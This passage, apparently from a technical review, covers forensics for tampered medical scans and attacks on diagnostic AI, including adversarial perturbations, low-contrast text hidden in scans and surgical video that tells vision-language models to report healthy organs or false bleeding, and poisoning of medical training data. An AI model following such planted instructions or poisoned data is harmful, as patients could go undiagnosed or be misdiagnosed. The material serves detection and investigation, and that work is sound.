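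Four fifths of the images in that study were fake. If only 1 X-ray in 1,000 were an edited fake and the radiologists' error rates stayed the same, about 1 in 220 of the X-rays they flagged as fake would be fake.

### Marking the altered region

Manipulation localisation produces a map, or mask, of the pixels that someone altered. With an intact copy *x* of the altered image *x′*, the mask is easy to calculate:

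*Mᵢ* = 1 if |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| > *τ*, and 0 otherwise,

where *i* is a pixel and the threshold *τ* excludes trivial differences. An investigator who can retrieve the original from the scanner or a backup needs nothing more. Otherwise, software has to estimate the mask from the altered image alone. The usual measure of its accuracy is the overlap between the estimated and true regions, divided by the total area that the two cover together.

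The monograph by Yao and colleagues presents one passive and one proactive method for this. A passive method searches an ordinary image for traces of editing that it has learned to recognize from examples. The monograph's passive method comes from *Hierarchical Fine-Grained Image Forgery Detection and Localization* (2023). Its network has several branches that classify the type of forgery at increasing levels of detail, and it outputs a mask and a classification of the whole image as real or forged.

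A proactive method adds a faint protective signal to the image beforehand, so that later editing damages it. A simplified version shows why this reveals the location. Let *s* be the signal, which the software adds to the original *x*, and let *y* be the image that someone later checks. For each small block *B* of the image, the software calculates

*c* = Σ *yᵢsᵢ* / Σ *sᵢ*²,

where both sums run over the pixels in *B*. If the block is intact, *y* = *x* + *s*. As long as the signal is unrelated to the picture, *c* is then close to 1. If an attacker has replaced the block with generated tissue, the signal is missing and *c* is close to 0.

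*MaLP* (Asnani, Yin and colleagues, 2023) picks a signal at random from a learned set and adds it to an image, then uses trained networks to recover the signal and estimate which pixels someone has changed. The method was a response to the poor results of passive methods on generators absent from their training data. A proactive method like this one depends less on knowing the generator, because it looks for damage to a signal that the defender chose.

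The signal must be in the image before the attack, so it cannot protect scans already in an archive. It also alters every patient's scan slightly, which is a more serious drawback in medicine than in photography. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues found no medical products that used hidden watermarks, a related technique, and suggested this might be because noise could interfere with diagnosis. Researchers are still pursuing the idea, and *MITS-GAN* (2024) aims to protect medical scans from tampering.

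### Methods made for medical scans

Many passive methods work poorly on CT scans because they rely on the noise pattern of an ordinary camera sensor. A CT scanner calculates its image from many measurements, which gives the noise a different pattern. In tests reported in *Back-in-Time Diffusion* (Grabovski, Yasur and colleagues, 2024), SpliceBuster, a method designed for photographs, could not distinguish CT-GAN's altered scans from real ones at all.

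Grabovski and colleagues instead trained a diffusion model only on real scans, about 77,000 CT slices and 47,000 MRI slices. The model performs only one of its usual noise-removing steps on a suspect patch *x*, producing *x̂*, and the software calculates the average squared change:

score = (1/*n*)·Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)²,

where *n* is the number of pixels. The model has learned what real scans look like, so it should change generated tissue more than real tissue. The method needs no examples of fakes, which is a great advantage when new generators appear so often.

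The table shows results for the larger of two versions. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real scan, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Stable Diffusion is a public image generator that the researchers adapted to medical scans.

| Scans and editing tool | Tumour added | Tumour removed |
|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI, Stable Diffusion | 0.99 | 0.98 |
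| Lung CT, Stable Diffusion | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Lung CT, CT-GAN | 0.81 | 0.55 |

Grabovski and colleagues report averages of 0.90 for added tumours and 0.96 for removed ones. The 0.96 seems to be the average of the 0.98 and the smaller version's 0.94 on CT scans edited with Stable Diffusion, and to leave out the CT-GAN removals, which would lower it to about 0.82. Every competing method also failed on those removals, scoring 0.60 at best. The researchers say this is because CT-GAN adds noise that hides the traces, and because removing a tumour leaves no odd-looking anatomy.

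The method also needs someone to choose the patch it scores, and it does not draw a mask. Choosing a patch is easy for an added tumour because the radiologist can check each reported tumour. When a tumour has been removed, there is no reported tumour to check, so the software would have to search the whole scan. The 80 scans in the first CT-GAN trial averaged 224 slices. If each slice is 512 pixels across and each patch is 96, a scan has about 6,000 patches, and even a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 60 of them.

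In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to locate the change. They used ten image editors to turn 30,000 real images into 60,000 fakes, half with disease added and half with disease removed. The collection covers chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina, but not CT scans. For CT, *M3Dsynth* (2023) offers more than 8,000 scans in which three generators added or removed lung nodules.

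The MedForge model first draws a box around the suspicious region, then explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. Its verdicts were right for 99.2% of images, compared with 69% for Gemini 3 Pro, a general model that received only written guidance. When Chen and colleagues left four of the editors out of training, accuracy fell to 93.9%. The 93.9% figure overstates its accuracy on unfamiliar editors, because the test still included the six familiar ones. If the model did as well as before on the familiar editors, it caught about 87% of the fakes from the four new ones. Its false alarm rate also rose from 0.8% to 7.1%.

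The boxes were much less accurate than the verdicts, with an average overlap score of 0.31 out of 1. A box gets this score if it is the same size as the altered region and covers just under half of it, or if it contains the whole region but is about three times as large. Oversized boxes may be common, since training rewarded the model for covering the altered region and did not directly penalise large boxes. A large box may still show a doctor which lung to examine again, but it could include a real tumour beside a fake one.

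### Using the location in a clinic

Suppose a scan shows three tumours and the software reports only that someone has altered it. The doctor has reason to doubt all three tumours and every area that looks healthy. If a reliable mask of the altered area covers one tumour, the doctor can postpone a biopsy of that one and keep investigating the other two. If the mask covers healthy-looking tissue, someone may have removed a tumour there. The patient then needs another scan, because the mask cannot show how large the tumour was or whether it was malignant.

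The location of the tampering also helps the doctor decide how urgently to rescan and how much of the body to include. If the image was altered in an area that could affect treatment, an immediate rescan is justified. A repeat CT exposes the patient to more radiation, but scanning only the suspect region reduces the dose. Ideally, the radiologist reads the new scan at the scanner, because the attacker may still be able to alter images on their way to the workstation.

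A mask also lets a doctor check the software's conclusion against visible evidence. Chen and colleagues found that their model was right just as often without training to locate changes, but its explanations scored 54 out of 100, compared with 90 for the full model. Another AI model gave these scores, so they are only a rough measure, but they suggest that software can give the right verdict and point to the wrong evidence.

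Masks can be wrong, so a doctor should treat a marked tumour as unconfirmed rather than dismiss it. Real cancers can be wrongly dismissed, as they were by the radiologist who rejected three of ten. An unnecessary second scan usually does far less harm than leaving a cancer untreated because software marked it as fake.

For an investigator, the mask shows where to look for traces of the generator, since most of the scan is genuine tissue.

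### Digital signatures in DICOM files

A digital signature can show that a scan has changed without any analysis of the tissue. The scanner calculates a hash *H*(*x*) of the file *x*, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, and signs it with a secret key *k*:

*σ* = Sign(*k*, *H*(*x*)).

The radiologist's software recalculates the hash and uses a matching public key to check it against the signature *σ*. The check fails if even one pixel has been altered since signing, regardless of which generator the attacker used or how much noise they added, so a signature would expose the CT-GAN removals that every detector missed. Mirsky and colleagues said the best way to detect their attack is to have the scanner sign the scans.

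However, a failed check does not show what changed or why. Someone may have compressed the image or removed the patient's name from the file for legitimate reasons. CT scanners often store each slice as a separate file. When they do, the failed checks show which slices changed, but not where in each slice. The signature also does not protect against changes made before the scanner signs the file.

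A hospital could therefore combine signatures with localisation by checking every scan's signature automatically and running localisation software only on scans that fail. This would leave far fewer genuine scans for the software to flag wrongly. If an intact copy of an altered scan exists, subtracting one from the other would locate the changes better than the software.

The DICOM standard already allowed signatures in 2019, and some suppliers of hospital image systems offered them, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen any hospital system use them. They advised hospitals that turn signatures on to confirm that radiologists' software checks them.

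Signing scans still seems far from routine. In 2026, the RSNA announcement recommended attaching signatures automatically when staff take an image, and Wang and colleagues recommended using them along with file hashes and transfer logs. Until most scans carry a signature, a missing one is not a reason to suspect tampering.

### Motives and the lack of documented cases

Mirsky and colleagues list many possible motives, including murder, insurance fraud, falsifying or sabotaging research, and forcing a politician to resign. They also imagine a criminal who alters a few scans and demands payment to reveal which ones. Signatures would defeat that scheme because the hospital could find the altered files itself. Tordjman warns of fraudulent lawsuits over fabricated fractures. Wang and colleagues warn that people could edit their own normal X-rays to claim insurance or disability benefits.

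None of these researchers documents a real case. Mirsky and colleagues altered scans inside a working hospital's network as a security test. Wang and colleagues say they did not study actual fraud. Chen and colleagues call such manipulations "not merely hypothetical" but describe only what attackers could do. The evidence shows that the attack is feasible, but not how common it is.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Doctors could mistake tampering for a radiologist's error when a biopsy finds no cancer where a tumour was added to the scan, or when a tumour erased from the scan later grows. Software that reads scans can also invent findings, so a false finding in a report does not prove tampering. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, cites a test in which the older model GPT-4V described findings absent from the image 258 times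 in 412 responses. An investigator should first ask another radiologist whether the finding is visible in the stored scan.

The motive also affects which evidence an investigator can get. If someone else altered a patient's scan, the patient has good reason to agree to a new one, but a patient who altered their own scan may refuse. An insurer can ask the hospital for its copy, which will differ from the submitted image if the claimant edited the image after receiving it. The insurer can also require an independent scan before paying, although a fracture may have healed by then. When research fraud is suspected, a journal or university can ask for the original DICOM files and compare them with the published images.

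## Diagnostic models misled by perturbed images and planted text

An attacker who only wants to change a model's diagnosis can add an invisible perturbation to the scan instead of adding or erasing a tumour. If the model also takes text as input, a sentence hidden in the image or the patient's record can have the same effect, as can false articles in its training data. The scan still shows the patient's true condition, so a doctor who reads it can correct the error, and the risk is greatest when no doctor reads it.

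### Motives for changing a computer's diagnosis

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues described who might gain from such attacks. They wrote just after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first program that diagnoses from images without a doctor's input.

Most of the motives were financial. American insurers pay according to codes for a patient's diagnosis and treatment, and some doctors already choose the codes that pay most. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start asking for an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before paying. A dishonest doctor could then perturb an image to get a claim approved, and a dishonest insurer could perturb one to refuse it. A drug company could perturb the images used to measure patients' progress in a trial. One estimate put the median revenue of a cancer drug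 at up to $1.67 billion four years after approval.

Submitting a scan of someone who has the disease would be simpler than perturbing the patient's own, but an insurer could notice the swap by comparing the scan with the patient's earlier ones, since retinal photographs, X-rays and pictures of skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints. A perturbed image passes this check because it still shows the right patient. Perturbing a borderline image would be even safer for the fraudster, because specialists often disagree about such images and a reviewer could not be sure that the program was wrong.

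Finlayson and colleagues attacked three of their own models for detecting diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. The attacks were highly successful, whether or not the attacker had access to the model. The frauds they described were hypothetical.

### Perturbations that are easy to make and easy to detect

Models that read medical images can be fooled by smaller perturbations than models that classify ordinary photographs, according to Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They tested FGSM, a multi-step variant of FGSM, PGD and CW on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images. They attribute the weakness partly to the complex textures of biological tissue, to which the models are very sensitive. The models were also designed for large collections of everyday photographs and are more complicated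 than most medical tasks require, which makes their outputs change abruptly when the image changes slightly.

The same attacks were surprisingly easy to detect. A perturbation usually spreads far beyond the diseased area, so the numbers that the model calculates inside its network look unlike those for any normal image. One way to measure this is kernel density. If *z*(*x*) stands for the model's internal numbers for image *x*, and *x*₁ to *xₙ* are training images with the same label, the density is

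KD(*x*) = (1/*n*)·Σ exp(−|*z*(*x*) − *z*(*xⱼ*)|²/*σ*²),

where *σ* sets how close two images must be to count as similar. A low density means that the model has given the image a label whose other examples look quite different to it. In the main test, a simple detector that used only the model's internal numbers ranked an attacked image above a normal one in more than 98% of comparisons, for every attack and every type of image.

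That figure is less impressive when attacks are rare. If the detector's scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, 98% would mean catching about 72% of attacks with a 1% false alarm rate. The morph detector in the passport example had the same rates, and almost all its alarms were false.

These attackers also did not try to avoid detection. An attacker who knows the detector can look for a perturbation that changes the label while keeping the model's internal numbers close to normal. In 2021, Qingsong Yao and colleagues added such a constraint to existing attacks on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and the perturbed images got past a range of detectors. Their attacks required full access to the model. Ma and colleagues' finding that perturbed images are easy to detect therefore applies mainly to attackers who use standard tools.

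Later research has also tried to make the models themselves more robust. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) includes a benchmark of diagnostic models trained on attacked images.

### Radiologists and a model tested on altered mammograms

Researchers disagree about whether perturbations are the main danger, mostly because they differ on whether anyone looks at the image. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) describes perturbations as the most likely attack because they are certain to look realistic. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, reply in effect that a radiologist would notice the mismatch between an image that looks unchanged and a wrong diagnosis. They therefore tested the harder case, in which a generative model edits the visible tissue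 to fool both the program and the radiologist.

Researchers trained a diagnostic model on mammograms from a group of 1,284 women, then altered 438 test images by adding signs of cancer to healthy ones and removing those signs from the others. The model had classified 363 of the originals correctly, but it misclassified the altered versions of 251 of these (69.1%). It was wrong on 42 of the 44 images with signs of cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with signs added.

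Five breast-imaging specialists judged whether each image was real in a set where half were fake. They then studied 100 real images beside their altered versions and judged a new set.

| Reader's experience | Fakes recognised before | Fakes recognised after | Real images recognised before | Real images recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
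| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Only the reader with 12 years' experience clearly improved. The reader with 13 years' experience recognised more fakes but also doubted more real images, which suggests this reader had become more suspicious but no better at telling them apart.

As with lidar, an investigator needs to know the model's ordinary error rate. Without an attack, the model missed 30 of the 74 images with cancer (41%). If an attack makes it miss about 95% of them, a missed cancer is only 2.4 times as likely with an attack as without one. A false finding of cancer is better evidence of an attack, since it is about five times as likely with one.

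### Separating an attack from a camera fault or an unfamiliar patient

Suppose a program scores retinal photographs from 0 to 1 and refers patients above 0.5 to a specialist. A patient with diabetic eye disease scored 0.91 last year. This year's photograph scores 0.12, but an eye doctor can see the disease in it.

Someone may have perturbed the photograph before it reached the program. The camera may have a fault, such as a dirty lens or a wrong colour setting. Or the program's training data may have included few patients like this one, making its scores for them erratic. The table shows what an engineer should expect in each case.

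| Check | Perturbation | Camera fault | Unfamiliar population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the program's file with the camera's | They differ | They match | They match |
| Run the program on the camera's file | The score returns to about 0.9 | It stays low | It stays low |
| Compress the image slightly and run it again | The score often jumps | It usually changes little | It usually changes little |
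| Look at other patients from that camera | Mostly normal scores | Many wrong scores | Wrong scores for similar patients |
| Look at similar patients from other cameras | Normal scores | Normal scores | Many wrong scores |

The engineer should also run last year's version of the program, because a software update could have changed the score. If the attacker altered the image inside the camera, the two files would match, and the patient would need a new photograph from another camera.

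A single check is rarely enough to identify an attack. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 unexplained errors comes from an attack, and that compression changes the score in 90% of attacks and 5% of other errors. A change in the score then multiplies the odds of an attack by 18, which raises its probability to about 1 in 57. If the files also differ, which happens in every attack but only 2% of other errors, the odds increase by another factor of 50 and become almost even, assuming that the two checks are independent. Nobody seems to have measured such rates in a clinic.

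Running the program on the camera's file also recovers the original prediction, and does so more reliably than denoising the perturbed image. For the patient, the eye doctor's reading has already settled the diagnosis. The prediction matters more when the program is used on its own, or when an insurer or a drug trial has to know what the program would have reported.

The investigation may be most valuable for finding other patients whose photographs were altered. The attacker normally computes a different perturbation for each image, so the clinic cannot search its archive for one pattern. It can run a detector on every stored photograph and check which ones passed through the same computer. In an archive of 50,000 photographs, a false alarm rate of 1% would flag about 500 genuine ones. The clinic would not have to recall those patients, because a doctor can still see the disease in a perturbed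 photograph. At two minutes each, one doctor could review all 500 in about 17 hours. If the attack had edited the tissue shown in the images, many of the patients would need new scans.

### Hidden instructions in medical images

Some newer systems use general vision-language models to describe scans and draft reports. These systems are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in the material the model reads. The attacker does not need access to the model or any mathematics.

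In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested these attacks on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. The images included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and microscope images of stained tissue. In 594 attacks, the researchers told the models to report that the organ looked healthy, placing the instruction in the written request, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it. Some of the text in the images was tiny or almost the same shade as the background.

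| Model | Cancers missed normally | Cancers missed with a hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Hard-to-see text worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but low contrast made it much less effective on the two Claude models. The researchers also tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer. Only the ethical instructions helped, and only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where they cut the attack success rate from 65% to 28%. All 18 patients had cancer, so the experiment could not show whether hidden text makes models report tumours that aren't there.

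In a follow-up study, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 surgical video clips and found both missed findings and false alarms. The eight tasks included detecting bleeding or a sponge left in the body. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 80% of the time without an attack and 50% when false text stayed on screen throughout. The other three fell from 65–74% to 16–24%. When text falsely announced bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL was right about only 3% of clips without bleeding, compared with 70% normally. Models released since then may resist such text better.

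False text only near the start or end of a clip lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy from 65% to around 40%, so a hospital that saves only occasional frames could lose the evidence. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to describe the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before answering, the false text corrupted the descriptions as well as the verdict. An investigator who read only this written reasoning might conclude that the model had misperceived the video and never look for planted text.

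The exact image that the model received is better evidence. Increasing the contrast can reveal faint text, which the investigator can then cover before running the model again, as with planted text on a street. Medical images also often contain legitimate text, such as a patient's name or a measurement. In the surgical tests, false text that looked like information from the device misled GPT-o4-mini-high as much as an obvious label did.

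### False medical articles in training data

Planted text can also do harm before anyone uses the model. In data poisoning, an attacker adds false material to a model's training data. Alber and colleagues simulated this with The Pile, a popular collection of training text. A US health agency summarised the experiment in AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). The researchers had an AI model write 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours, as Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports, and trained language models on data that contained some of them.

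Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (short pieces of text), or 0.001% of the data, with false claims about vaccines increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning, and that the models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects the attacker had not targeted. The researchers estimated that poisoning a much larger model, trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100.

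A hospital could easily miss the damage. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the poisoned models did as well as before on standard tests. Alber and colleagues found that comparing a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships was a more useful check. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. The check can block a dangerous answer whatever caused it, but it doesn't identify which articles were responsible.

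For hospital systems that look up documents, instructions planted in web pages or clinical notes are often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*. An attacker who can reach the model itself may not need false articles. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, changing 1.1% of a model's internal values inserted false medical facts and left its performance on other medical tasks intact.

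An investigator can start to separate these causes by asking the model the same question without any documents. If the wrong answer disappears, it probably came from a document. If it remains, the investigator has to examine the model and its training data.

### Tracing an answer to a passage

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes software that finds the passages responsible for a model's answer. If a hospital's AI assistant read 200 passages from a patient's record and wrongly answered that penicillin was safe, an investigator could use the software to find the five passages that contributed most.

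TracLLM first divides the record into eight groups of 25 passages and scores each group. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and scores the halves, then repeats the process. After six rounds, each remaining group is a single passage. By then TracLLM has scored at most 58 groups, having discarded most of the record in the early rounds.

To score a group *g*, the software adds the groups to the model's input one by one in random order. It measures how much *g* raises the probability of the wrong answer *O*:

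*φ*(*g*) = P(*O* | earlier groups and *g*) − P(*O* | earlier groups).

It repeats this with several random orders, then averages only the largest increases, for example the top fifth. This helps when passages work together. Suppose one planted note contains an instruction to trust Dr Lee's comments over the allergy list, and another contains a false comment by Dr Lee that penicillin is safe. Either note may have little effect alone, so its score is high only in the orders where the other note is already present. Averaging over all orders would dilute those high scores.

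The table compares TracLLM with three simpler methods. Precision is the share of a method's chosen passages that the attacker had planted. Each range covers three datasets, using Llama 3.1-8B.

| Method | Hidden instructions, precision | Time | False articles, precision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 359–645 s | 78–89% | 96–144 s |
| Testing each passage alone | 94–98% | 4–5 s | 75–87% | 2 s |
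| Removing one passage at a time | 17–21% | 182–464 s | 24–34% | 19–33 s |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 21–25% | 2–3 s | 61–74% | 1 s |

TracLLM found 77–84% of the passages with hidden instructions and 79–89% of the false articles. Removing one passage at a time failed because the attacker had planted several that could each produce the wrong answer, so the answer stayed wrong when one was removed. Asking the model for its sources is risky because planted instructions can also mislead it about those.

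Testing each passage alone did almost as well as TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time. The tests favoured this quick method because a single planted passage was usually enough to cause the wrong answer. An investigator could therefore start with it and use TracLLM if no single passage explains the answer. Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM will find the responsible passages if all of them are needed to produce the answer or if any one is enough, provided the investigator asks for at least as many passages as are responsible. Real records may not fit either case neatly.

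Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on stories, meeting transcripts, encyclopedia articles and general questions, but not on clinical records. A patient's record may repeat the same outdated sentence in dozens of notes, which could spread responsibility for an output over more passages than the investigator asks TracLLM to return. Finding the passage also does not prove an attack. When the researchers used TracLLM to trace Google's advice to put glue in pizza sauce, the source was a joke on Reddit, and in a hospital it could be a staff member's mistake.

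### Narrowing down poisoned training data

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) traces one wrong answer back to the training examples that caused it. It removes large groups of harmless examples until only the harmful ones are left. Testing examples one at a time would not help, because poisoning usually depends on many examples together.

It estimates how each training example affected the model and sorts the examples into two groups with different effects. It then adjusts the model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from one of the groups, which is much cheaper than training it again. Let *F* be the original model, *F*⁻ the adjusted one, *x* the input that went wrong and *y* the wrong answer. The group is innocent if

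ℓ(*F*(*x*), *y*) ≥ ℓ(*F*⁻(*x*), *y*),

where ℓ is the loss, which is low when the model is confident in *y*. In other words, the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer without the group. The software discards the innocent group, divides the remaining examples again and repeats the test.

In one test on small photographs, removing a poisoned group raised the model's loss from 0.09 to 6.91, while removing a clean group lowered it to 0.02. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, 98.4–99.8% of the examples the software flagged were poisoned, and it found 96.8–99.9% of all poisoned examples. A search took between two minutes and three and a half hours.

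Even a precision of 99.8% could lead to false accusations. In the largest test, an attacker had poisoned a tenth of 2.6 million photographs of faces, so that precision would still mean wrongly flagging about 500 clean ones. An investigator should look for a supplier who provided many of the flagged examples, since one or two could be errors.

Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to hide. In one test, the attacker added 10,000 harmless examples designed to blur the boundary between the groups. Precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the poisoning's success rate also fell, from 99.8% to 21%.

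These tests used photographs and computer programs, including malware, but no medical data. Several of the attacks poisoned 10% of the training data, ten thousand times the share that Alber and colleagues poisoned with false medical articles. The models also chose from a list of labels instead of writing text. The method might work much less well on a medical language model.

A hospital could not run the software alone, because it needs the model's internal values and all its training data. The developer would have to do the search, and might be investigating its own negligence. Some hospitals train a shared model together without pooling their patient data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adapts poison forensics to this arrangement to find the participant who supplied the poison.

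### Cybersecurity rules and incident reports for medical devices

Medical-device law covers the security of these systems in general terms. Since March 2023, US law has required makers of new internet-capable devices to show the FDA how they will monitor and fix security weaknesses, provide updates, and list the device's software components. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 on devices that use AI lists data poisoning and model evasion, which includes perturbed images, among the threats to consider. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to consider information security when they develop software and to specify the protection that a hospital's network must provide.

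Reporting duties depend mainly on harm. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it recurred. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries. In the European Union, manufacturers have 15 days to report most serious incidents, ten for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and two for a serious threat to public health.

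A reporter can describe a suspected attack on a model in the free text of the American or European form. Both forms also use an international list of codes for device problems, which covers breaches of computer security but seems to have no specific code for a perturbed image, a planted instruction or poisoned training data. A regulator who searched by code would probably find such cases mixed with ordinary software errors and network intrusions. The free-text description would be more useful if it gave the model's version, stated where the hospital had preserved the exact input, and reported what happened when engineers ran the model on it again.

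Many attacks may never be reported to a device regulator. If a radiologist notices the wrong answer in time, nobody is injured, and it is debatable whether a model has malfunctioned when it responds to a perturbed image as designed. A general chatbot that a doctor consults may not legally be a medical device. A perturbation that only changes what an insurer pays harms no patient, so the insurer would probably treat it as fraud and have no reason to tell the regulator.

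## Evidence, access and legal duties after a suspected attack

Almost every diagnosis described so far starts with the exact input that the model received. After a real incident, that input may be on another organisation's computer, or nobody may have saved it. The law may also limit how long anyone can keep a patient's scan or an image of a traveller's face. An investigator also needs the version of the model that processed the input.

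In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) propose a general process for investigating AI systems after something has gone wrong. They organise it by what the investigator can access, because this limits the possible findings for any type of AI. They offer the process as a starting point and have not yet evaluated it on a collection of real investigations.

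### Access levels and phases of an investigation

White-box access means having the model's weights (the internal values it has learned), its training data and the records of how the developer made it. Grey-box access covers records of the model's use, such as logs, the instructions it received and the documents it could look up. An investigator with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, and must ask the supplier for anything else. In practice, access is often incomplete, and an investigator may have the weights but not the training data.

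The investigation has four phases at every level. Investigators collect the evidence, preserve it so that they can prove nobody has changed it, analyse it to find the likely cause, and report their findings to managers, a regulator or a court. Possible causes include poisoned training data, hidden instructions, false documents, and a model that works as designed but still gives a harmful answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the search for a cause "attribution", a word that can also mean identifying a tool or a person.

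In one example, an AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The supplier traces this with high confidence to poisoned training examples. The firm has only its own records, but it can show that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator can show that the assistant behaves harmfully but can't tell why, and then learns that the supplier has already updated the model.

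### A hospital using a supplier's model

Suppose a hospital uses a supplier's model to draft reports from scans and patients' records. For one patient, the model drafts a report of clear lungs, and a busy doctor signs it. Eight months later, a radiologist sees a tumour in the archived scan. Someone may have perturbed the image, hidden text in it, planted a false note in the record or poisoned the training data. The model may also have made a mistake without any attack.

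| Investigator | Evidence within reach | Likely findings |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital (grey-box) | The archived scan, the patient's record, logs and the instructions to the model | Whether someone changed the scan or the record, and whether removing the change corrects the answer |
| Supplier (white-box) | The weights, earlier versions of the model and the training data | Whether an update or poisoned examples caused the error |
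| Regulator (black-box) | The draft report and whatever the others provide | That the product gave a dangerous answer, but rarely why |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun would expect the supplier to reach the firmest conclusion and the regulator the weakest. That makes sense for poisoned training data, which the hospital cannot search, but less so for hidden text. If the hospital finds faint writing in the scan and the model reports the tumour once someone covers the writing, the hospital has a strong finding without seeing the weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also acknowledge that the supplier's methods for linking an answer to particular training examples are often approximate.

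The supplier also can't investigate the scan unless the hospital shares it. If the supplier built its product on another company's general-purpose model, it may not have the weights or training data either, and would have to ask that company for them.

A border agency would typically have the passport photograph and the gate's records, but it may have deleted the live picture of the traveller. A vehicle operator that develops its own driving software would have white-box access, but the car may have stored too little sensor data for that access to help.

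### The order in which evidence disappears

Investigators of ordinary computers collect evidence in the order it is likely to be lost, from the contents of memory to archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems.

| Evidence, most fleeting first | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| 1. Memory of the processor running the model | May disappear before the request ends |
| 2. The complete input, including instructions and retrieved documents | Usually until the request ends, unless the software logs it |
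| 3. Network traffic and commands to other software | Only while in transit, unless someone is capturing it |
| 4. Memory of the server | Until the program overwrites it or stops |
| 5. Logs of requests and answers | Until someone deletes them, if logging was on |
| 6. The collection of documents the model can look up | Changes whenever someone adds, edits or removes a document |
| 7. Saved records of an AI agent's actions | Depends on the software |
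| 8. The model's weights | Stable, but usually only the supplier has them |
| 9. Training data and its history | Most stable, but usually only the original developer has them |

The first four kinds of evidence will be gone by the time the radiologist finds the tumour, unless the hospital or supplier arranged to record them. The evidence that lasts longest is often the most useful for explaining a poisoned model, but the hospital is the least likely to have it.

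The order should depend on the case. For example, a nurse might correct a patient's record the same afternoon, while the logs remain for months. The hospital should then copy the record before exporting the logs, even though the logs come earlier in the list.

### What it takes to rerun a decision

An ordinary log might contain the time, the patient's number and the model's answer. This shows that the model made a mistake, but an investigator who wants to know why has to run the model again. The answer *y* depends on more than the scan:

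*y* = *f*ᵥ(*p*(*x*), *r*, *s*).

Here *x* is the scan file, *p* the preprocessing applied to it, *v* the model version, *r* any documents the software retrieved, and *s* the settings and random choices used to produce the answer. If any of these is missing, a rerun may give a different answer for reasons unrelated to an attack.

Preprocessing is easy to overlook. Suppose a scan is 1,024 pixels across and the model accepts images 256 pixels across. The software could keep every fourth pixel in each direction or average each block of 16 pixels. If an attacker has randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 2 brightness levels, keeping every fourth pixel preserves the full change, while averaging reduces it to about 2/√16, or half a level. An investigator who reruns an attacked file with newer software that averages might get the right answer and wrongly conclude that the file was normal.

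Random choices in generating output matter mostly for models that write text. If a model gives a particular wrong answer in 5% of runs, there is a 60% chance that ten reruns will never produce it (0.95¹⁰), so failing to reproduce an error in a few runs is weak evidence that its cause has gone. An investigator would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing this wrong answer at least once.

The version is hardest to establish from outside, because a supplier can update a model without telling its customers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a timestamped record that ties an answer to the version and circumstances that produced it. One way to make such a record is to sign hashes, as a scanner can sign its images:

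*σ* = Sign(*k*, [*H*(*x*), *H*(*p*), *H*(*θ*), *H*(*r*), *s*, *y*, *t*]),

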